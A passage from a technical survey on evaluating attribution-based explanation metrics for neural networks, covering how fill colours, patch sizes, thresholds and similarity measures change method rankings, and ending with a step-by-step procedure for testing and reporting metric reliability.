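Other recent work uses known answers to test attribution methods rather than metrics. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) evaluated nine methods this way and found significant limitations. It warns that an explanation can reproduce a model's output without reflecting how the model reached it.

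No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the Perfect Explanation and Random Output tests on other robustness metrics. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe their tests as a benchmark for rejecting metrics. A metric that fails on a simple case is unlikely to work on a real network, but one that passes may still fail there.

### Three reliable metrics with three different winners

A metric can be repeatable and still give a wrong explanation a high score. Sarpong and Commey describe a measure of faithfulness that checks whether the attributions add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its prediction for a reference input. Methods built to satisfy this rule pass automatically. In the four-pixel example, with a black image as the reference, the correct map (5, 3, 1, 0) and the reversed map (0, 1, 3, 5) both add up to the required 9, so both pass.

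Choosing a metric is harder when all the candidates are sensible. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (November 2026) compares infidelity with two metrics that use only an explanation's top features. Sufficiency is how much the model's score falls when only those features are kept, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is how much the score falls when those features are removed, so higher is better.

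The paper's example is a model with four features that gives the full input a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The model's scores for the pairs of features that matter here are:

- features one and two: 1
- features two and three: 7
- features three and four: 6
- features one and four: 5

Three explanations of this prediction then get the following results, with the top two features used for sufficiency and comprehensiveness:

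| Explanation | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first explanation matches the effect of removing each feature exactly, so its infidelity is 0. But its top two features score only 1 on their own, which gives it the worst sufficiency, 20 − 1 = 19. The second explanation identifies the pair that scores highest on its own. The third identifies the pair whose removal does the most damage, since the remaining features score only 1. Any two of the three metrics rank at least one pair of explanations in opposite orders.

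The model is ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its score. The metrics are also stable. Suppose harmless noise shifts each of the model's scores by up to 0.25 and leaves the explanations unchanged. The gaps in the table are wide enough to keep every ranking the same, so all three metrics would have a perfect IEC under this noise, even though each ranks a different explanation first.

### Reliability doesn't settle what to measure

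*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* considers three possible reasons why these criteria disagree. People may have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they may share an idea that leaves important details open, or they may be measuring the same quantity with different errors. Better measurement can resolve only the last. The paper argues that most of the disagreement comes from the open details: what claim about the model to read from an explanation, which altered inputs to check it with, and how to combine the results.

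In the example, infidelity tests whether the attribution scores predict the effect of removing each feature. Sufficiency tests whether the named features are enough to support the prediction, and comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on them. The scores alone don't show which of these properties they are meant to have, so the choice of metric has to depend on their intended use.

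The paper applies this to loan refusals in the United States, where lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. The procedure divides the difference between their risk scores among the applicant's factors and reports the factors with the largest shares.

Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to the risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the joint effect equally, so credit history and credit use get 2 each, and a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either credit history or credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the record of credit use were wrong,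 the applicant would have no reason to check it based on the notice.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always work either. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting just one changes nothing. Both factors then score zero, although together they caused the penalty. Each ranking can be computed exactly and would come out the same every time, so the lender couldn't learn from a perturbation test which one to use.

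## Choosing settings and repairing a metric that fails

After deciding what a metric should measure, a tester still has to choose its settings. A faithfulness metric needs a colour to replace removed pixels and a number of pixels to remove at a time. A localisation metric may need a threshold, and a randomisation metric needs a way to compare two maps. These choices should not determine which attribution method ranks first, but they often do.

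### The colour of a removed pixel

In an early demonstration, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and scored its explanations on all 10,000 test images. They compared four attribution methods: sensitivity (the size of the gradient), Input×Gradient, SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes credit backwards through the network. As a baseline, they added an edge detector that does not use the network.

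One of their metrics works much like Pixel-Flipping. It removes up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, starting with those with the highest attribution, and averages the drop in the network's confidence. A larger drop is better. Input×Gradient ranked first when they filled the removed pixels with the dataset's average colour, but SHAP ranked first when they used random colours.

This is partly because filling pixels with an average colour doesn't erase an edge. If every pixel along the outline of a ship turns grey, a grey outline remains and the network can still recognise the shape. Random colours break the outline up. Deep Taylor decomposition highlights edges, so the grey fill removes less of the evidence its maps highlight.

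They also removed pixels in the opposite order, starting with the lowest attribution, where a small drop is good. The fill colour no longer affected the ranking, but it was roughly the reverse of the earlier one. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and Input×Gradient came last. An edge detector gives low values to flat areas such as sky, and replacing sky with a single colour causes only a small drop, so a method can rank first without using the network at all.

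### How many pixels to remove at once

The size of the removed patch matters for a similar reason. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) tested attribution methods on 566 ImageNet photographs, removing 112 pixels per step and filling them with the image's mean colour. It scored each map by the area under the drop in the class score, so higher is better. After 5% of the pixels had been removed, a map of random numbers scored 0.203 on the network VGG16, while GradCAM++ and Occlusion each scored 0.130.

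Random numbers probably scored better than two established methods because, as with scrambled maps, scattered dots damage a photograph more than one compact gap does, not because random numbers explain the network better. Removing square patches instead of single pixels would make the two kinds of damage more alike. Integrated Gradients, whose maps are also scattered, scored 0.262.

### Agreement between images

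Tomsett and colleagues also measured whether different images lead a metric to the same ranking of attribution methods. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic for agreement between raters, with each image as a rater:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement between the images' rankings and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. If Dₒ is half of Dₑ, α is 0.5. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

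| Metric | Methods ranked | Average colour | Random colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest attribution first, 100 pixels | Four and the edge detector | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Highest attribution first, 100 pixels | Four | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Lowest attribution first, 100 pixels | Four and the edge detector | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Lowest attribution first, 100 pixels | Four | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Correlation with single-pixel drops | Four and the edge detector | 0.18 | 0.10 |
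| Correlation with single-pixel drops | Four | 0.04 | 0.09 |

No metric came close to 0.65. The edge detector raised several of the values because its rank was consistent across images, so adding an obviously odd candidate can make a metric look more reliable than it is. The number of pixels removed also affected α, which for the first metric, with the average colour and the edge detector included, was 0.29 after 20 pixels and 0.48 after 100.

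A low α can come from real differences between images as well as from noise in the metric. One attribution method may be better for frogs and another for trucks, in which case the rankings should differ. Scoring the same images again with new random draws would separate the two causes, since only the real differences would recur. Tomsett and colleagues present their numbers as an illustration from one network and recommend that users repeat the checks on their own model and data.

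The follow-up study *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* used metrics that don't remove any pixels. Each test image is a mosaic of four photographs, two of which show the class to be explained. One metric, precision, is the share of positive attribution that falls on those two. A map with 8 of its 10 units of positive attribution there scores 0.8, and one that spreads it evenly scores 0.5.

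With ResNet-50, precision reached an α of 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars, and 0.71 on mosaics from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. With the smaller network VGG11, α stayed below 0.6. The metric therefore passes the usual standard on one network and fails it on another, so a published α is weak evidence about a different model.

The higher values may come partly from having no fill colour to choose, but the network, images and attribution methods also changed. A map can also reach high agreement without being useful. The study points out that a map marking just one pixel in the correct photograph gets a perfect score.

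### Other networks, datasets and stages of training

In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024), Duan, Li and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods under 26 combinations of network, dataset and order of removal. They used six convolutional networks and four datasets, covering aerial images, food, everyday scenes and ImageNet. They compared the rankings using Spearman correlations and called values above 0.8 strong.

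| What differed between the two rankings | Comparisons | Strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| The network | 18 | 2 |
| The dataset | 18 | 5 |
| The order of removal | 9 | 0 |

This standard is fairly strict. With eight methods, moving the first-place method to fifth and leaving the others in order lowers the correlation to 0.76. Still, that move would change which method a project picks.

The rankings hardly changed during training. For a ResNet-18 trained on aerial images, the ranking after 200 rounds of training differed in only one respect from the rankings after 100 and 150 rounds. If random noise in the metric caused the disagreement between networks, it should have scrambled these rankings too. The metric seems to reflect a stable difference between networks, which could be in how well the attribution methods work or in how the networks handle missing pixels.

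Duan and colleagues also tried ROAD's fill, which blends in the surrounding pixels, on four of the combinations. None of the correlations between them was strong, so even this better fill did not make a ranking from one combination hold for the others.

Their remedy, Meta-Rank, pools the rankings from all the combinations. If one method beats another in 20 of 26 combinations, their scores should differ by about ln(20/6), or 1.2. Input×Gradient came first with 2.32, Integrated Gradients second with 2.07 and Deconvolution last with −3.97. The gap of 0.25 between the top two means that Input×Gradient would win about 56% of the time, or in 15 of 26 combinations. These scores are enough to rule out Deconvolution, but a project with one network and one dataset should run its own comparison of the top two.

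### Thresholds and reference shapes

Localisation metrics, which don't remove pixels, also have settings. In *Unpacking the Evaluators*, Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026) varied the reference shape that marks the object (a full mask, an outline, a box or a point), the metric, and whether the metric uses the attributions themselves (soft) or only a list of the highest-ranked pixels (hard).

The four-pixel map (5, 3, 1, 0) shows how a threshold works. Suppose the object again covers pixels one and two. The soft score is Relevance Mass Accuracy, which is 0.89. The hard score is the share of the selected pixels inside the object, so it depends on how many pixels the tester selects:

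| Pixels selected | Hard score |
|---|---|
| Top quarter | 1.00 |
| Top half | 1.00 |
| Top three quarters | 0.67 |
| All | 0.50 |

Karagoz and colleagues ranked combinations of attribution method and reference shape twice, once with the soft metrics and once with the hard ones. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.67 on simple two-dimensional shapes, 0.42 on both brain scans and three-dimensional shapes, and −0.17 on chest scans, slightly worse than no agreement. Switching between soft and hard metrics on the chest scans changed the best-matching reference shape for three of the four attribution methods.

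They then tried ten thresholds, from the top 1% of pixels to all of them. The Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart the highlighted area and the object are at their worst point, changed most, presumably because one stray pixel can determine it. The Pointing-Game was highly stable, but this is no reason to prefer it, because it uses only the single highest attribution, which every threshold keeps.

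They recommend reporting soft and hard scores together, along with how the hard scores change with the threshold.

### One randomisation test, two verdicts

Randomisation metrics give a better score when the maps from before and after scrambling the weights are less similar. But "similarity" can mean several things, as the results for one new attribution method show.

Zimmermann and Loho propose SplitLRP, which splits a trained network into two parts that contain no negative weights and then passes credit backwards through them. To test it, they replaced the weights in the last three fully connected layers of VGG16 with random numbers and compared the explanation maps before and after. Their measures included Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the ranking of the pixel values, and SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and local structure to measure visual similarity.

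| Attribution method | Rank correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP, four versions | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.446 to 0.562 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.274 | 0.716 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.082 | 0.621 |

SplitLRP fails completely when judged by rank correlation, because scrambling the layers that make the final decision left its ranking of the pixels almost unchanged. But it depends on the weights more than DeepLIFT does when judged by SSIM, so a paper that reported only one of these measures could reach either conclusion, depending on which it chose.

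A change of scale could explain the conflict. If scrambling the weights multiplies every attribution by 0.4, the order of the pixels stays the same and the rank correlation is 1, but SSIM falls to about (2 × 0.4 / (1 + 0.4²))² = 0.48, ignoring the small constants in its formula. This explanation would apply only if the maps were compared at their original scale. People usually see heatmaps after rescaling, which hides a uniform change of scale.

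Zimmermann and Loho accept the less favorable result and describe SplitLRP as fairly insensitive to the scrambling. A third measure, which compares the directions of edges in the maps, supports this conclusion with values of 0.994 to 0.998. Zimmermann and Loho suggest that signals grow so large in a network without negative weights that changes in the last layers hardly affect the result.

The simplest repair is to put both maps on the same scale before comparing them, and to report a measure of order next to a measure of appearance. If the two measures still conflict, the tester can look at a few pairs of maps to see what changed.

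### A randomisation test without a similarity measure

The efficient randomisation test, one of the ten metrics that Klotz and colleagues examined on aerial images, avoids the choice because it measures only how much the map's complexity rises when the weights are scrambled. An edge detector returns the same map before and after scrambling, so the complexity doesn't rise and the detector fails the test, as it should. The test also needs only one scrambled network instead of one for each layer.

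But the repaired metric can still miss large changes in a map. In the four-pixel example, random weights of (2, 0, 4, 1) change the map for class A from (5, 3, 1, 0) to (2, 0, 4, 1). If entropy is the measure of complexity, it rises only from 0.94 to 0.96. Three of the four attributions changed a great deal, but the score barely changed because both maps are about equally concentrated. The method that reverses every map gets exactly the same result.

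The efficient test's MC of 0.68 on the aerial images was higher than the original test's 0.57 to 0.66 on the small datasets. But the networks, images and attribution methods all differ between the two studies, so this isn't evidence that the repair worked. A fair comparison would run both versions on the same maps.

### Searching for the best setting

Metrics have many possible settings, and Hedström and colleagues suggest automating the choice, with MC as the target. They tried this on Faithfulness Correlation, the metric whose rankings were close to chance in their benchmark. They tested 12 settings, combining three replacement values with four sizes for the random groups of pixels. Filling groups of 102 pixels with the mean value scored best, and the results varied little.

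In a search like this, one setting will score highest even if all of them are equally good. Suppose all 12 settings have the same true MC, and each measurement is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest of the 12 measurements will exceed the true value by about 0.016 on average. A tester should therefore measure the chosen setting again on new images before reporting its score. Zimmermann and Loho did this when tuning attribution methods, choosing the settings on 50 photographs and testing them on the other 566.

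The more serious risk is that a setting can get a high MC for the wrong reason, since MC measures consistency and not correctness. On MNIST, for example, a black fill would probably give steadier scores than random colours because it adds no randomness of its own, so a search for the highest MC could select it. But the background of these digits is already black, so filling a background pixel with black changes nothing. The gaps on the left side of a 3 distinguish it from an 8, and a metric with a black fill can't detect that a map was right to highlight them.

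The range of settings should therefore be based on what removal means for the data, and MC should be used only to choose among the settings in that range. A further check is whether the chosen setting still gives bad scores to maps that contain no information about the model.

### Subtracting the score of the reversed map

Some repairs change the metric's formula instead of its settings. The Quality Gap Estimate (QGE), from Eiras-Franco and colleagues, scores a map twice, once as it is and once with its ranking reversed, and subtracts the second score from the first:

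QGE = Ψ(map) − Ψ(reversed map)

Reversing a map swaps the highest attribution with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. The map (0.1, −0.1, 9, 4) becomes (4, 9, −0.1, 0.1).

Subtracting the reversed map's score compares each score with a baseline. Suppose two images both score 0.60 on a metric where high is good, and their reversed maps score 0.20 and 0.58. The gaps are 0.40 and 0.02. The order of the features matters for the first image, and the map gets it roughly right. For the second image, almost any order would have scored about as well.

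The more common baseline is the score of a random map, but a single random map may be unusually good or bad. Eiras-Franco and colleagues compared the two approaches by scoring all 3,628,800 possible rankings of ten features for each of several rows of a table. QGE put 85% of pairs of rankings in the same order as the original metric. Reaching the same agreement with random maps required more than six maps per explanation, while QGE needs only one extra score.

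QGE's advantage over one random map shrinks when the metric removes single pixels. On ImageNet, its lead in Kendall's tau was between 0.11 and 0.15 when the metric removed blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, and between 0.02 and 0.04 when it removed single pixels.

### What happened to reliability

Eiras-Franco and colleagues then measured MC with three attribution methods, K = 5 and three runs. The results for a small network on fMNIST were:

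| Metric | MC after subtracting a random map's score | MC with QGE |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Flipping | 0.579 | 0.801 |
| Relevance Rank Accuracy | 0.599 | 0.598 |
| Relevance Mass Accuracy | 0.585 | 0.587 |

Neither column shows the unmodified metrics. Unmodified Pixel-Flipping had an MC of 0.611 on fMNIST in 2023, though with six attribution methods instead of three, so the gain over the unmodified metric is probably somewhat smaller than it appears from the table.

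The four-pixel example shows how the subtraction can improve the response to damage. Low areas are good for Pixel-Flipping in that example, so a large negative gap is good. Blacking out pixels one and two makes the model switch to class B, and Input×Gradient still explains class A correctly:

| Image | Area for the map | Area for the reversed ranking | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.5 | 26.5 | −17 |
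| Damaged | 0.5 | 3.5 | −3 |

The ordinary area falls, which counts as an improvement, so the metric fails the damage test. With the subtraction it passes, because the gap goes from −17 to −3, which counts as worse.

However, the explanation didn't get worse. The class A score dropped from 9 to 1, which limits how large the gap can be for any ranking. Dividing each gap by the class score gives −1.9 before the damage and −3 after, which would again count as an improvement. At least in this example, the repaired metric passes because it follows the model's output. The rise from 0.579 to 0.801 may have the same cause. A tester can check this by repeating the damage test with each gap divided by the class score.

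The localisation metrics gained nothing from QGE, probably because it didn't change how they ranked the maps. For Relevance Mass Accuracy on random maps, QGE raised Kendall's tau with the original metric by 0.50 compared with subtracting a random map's score. Subtracting one random score from another should leave a tau of about 0.5, so a gain of 0.50 means that QGE ranked the maps exactly as the original metric did.

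### Why Faithfulness Correlation needs a different repair

QGE gave almost no benefit for Faithfulness Correlation. Its lead in Kendall's tau was 0.007 on one ImageNet network and 0.009 on another, compared with 0.37 and 0.40 for Faithfulness Estimate. Eiras-Franco and colleagues attribute the small benefit to the instability of Faithfulness Correlation.

One way to reverse a ranking is to change the sign of every attribution, which also changes the sign of a correlation. If the metric uses the same random groups of pixels for both maps, a score of 0.3 becomes −0.3, and the gap between the two scores is 0.6. This gap is always twice the original score, so it adds no information. If the metric draws new groups for the reversed map, the gap amounts to the sum of two runs of the metric on the original map. This reduces the random variation relative to the score by about 30%, but running the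 metric twice without reversing the map would do the same.

Drawing more groups is a more direct repair. With n groups and a true correlation of r, the random error is roughly (1 − r²)/√n. Suppose two attribution methods have true scores of about 0.30 and 0.35. With 100 groups, the error in each score is about 0.09, and the metric misorders the methods about 35% of the time. With 1,600 groups, the error is about 0.02, and the order is wrong about 6% of the time. This takes 16 times as many passes through the model but no new maps.

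An option that takes less computation is to use the same random groups and fill colours for every attribution method on a given image. Part of the random error then cancels when the tester compares the methods. The ranking could still depend on that particular draw, so the comparison needs repeating with at least one other draw.

### A procedure for one project

A team choosing an attribution method for its own model can test its metrics in this order, starting with the steps that take the least computation. Computing the maps is often the slow part, and the first four steps can reuse them for any metric that scores a finished map. For example, a team with 500 images and four attribution methods computes 2,000 maps, no matter how many metric settings it tries.

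1. Write down what people will conclude from the explanations, and choose metrics that measure that. A heatmap that people use to find the most important region needs a different metric from a list of numbers that they will add up.
2. Score the same maps twice with different random draws. If the ranking of the attribution methods changes, increase the number of draws until it stops changing.
3. Score random, scrambled and reversed maps alongside the real ones, with the settings the team intends to use. Complexity metrics can't detect scrambling, so for them only the random maps are informative.
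4. List the settings that someone could reasonably defend, such as two fill colours and three patch sizes, and repeat the comparison under all six combinations.
5. Run the harmless and damaging perturbations on both the input and the weights. For faithfulness metrics, also score the old maps on the damaged model.
6. Repeat the final comparison on images that played no part in choosing the settings.

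The fourth step determines how strongly the team can state its result. If one attribution method wins under all six combinations, the team can say that the choice of settings doesn't matter. If it wins under four and loses under two, the metric doesn't separate the methods, unless there is a reason to trust some settings more. Picking the most convenient combination after seeing the results would hide this disagreement.

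For others to judge the result, a report needs:

- the version of the software, every setting of the metric, and whether high or low scores are good,
- the attribution methods, the number of images, and the number behind each p-value,
- the noise levels and the share of predictions that changed at each one,
- the four consistency values for the input test and for the weight test, with their chance levels,
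- the scores of the random and reversed maps,
- the ranking under each combination of settings, including the ones that disagree.

A team should drop a metric for ranking attribution methods if the ranking still changes between identical runs, even with as many random draws as the team can run. It should also drop the metric if random maps score as well as real ones, or if two equally sensible settings give opposite results. It should also drop a faithfulness metric if maps computed from the intact model score no worse on a damaged model than on the intact one.

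Other bad results are weaker evidence against a metric. A low IAC under harmless noise matters little if the ranking holds and nobody uses a fixed cut-off. If a faithfulness score stays high after damage, the explanation may be a correct one of the broken model. A low MC is a reason to check the separate values, which may show that a single wrong setting, such as the direction of the score, caused it.

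If no metric passes the tests, the team can still choose an attribution method based on what its formula computes, how long it takes to run, and how it behaves on a small model whose workings are known. The team should then explain its choice using those criteria and not publish a ranking.
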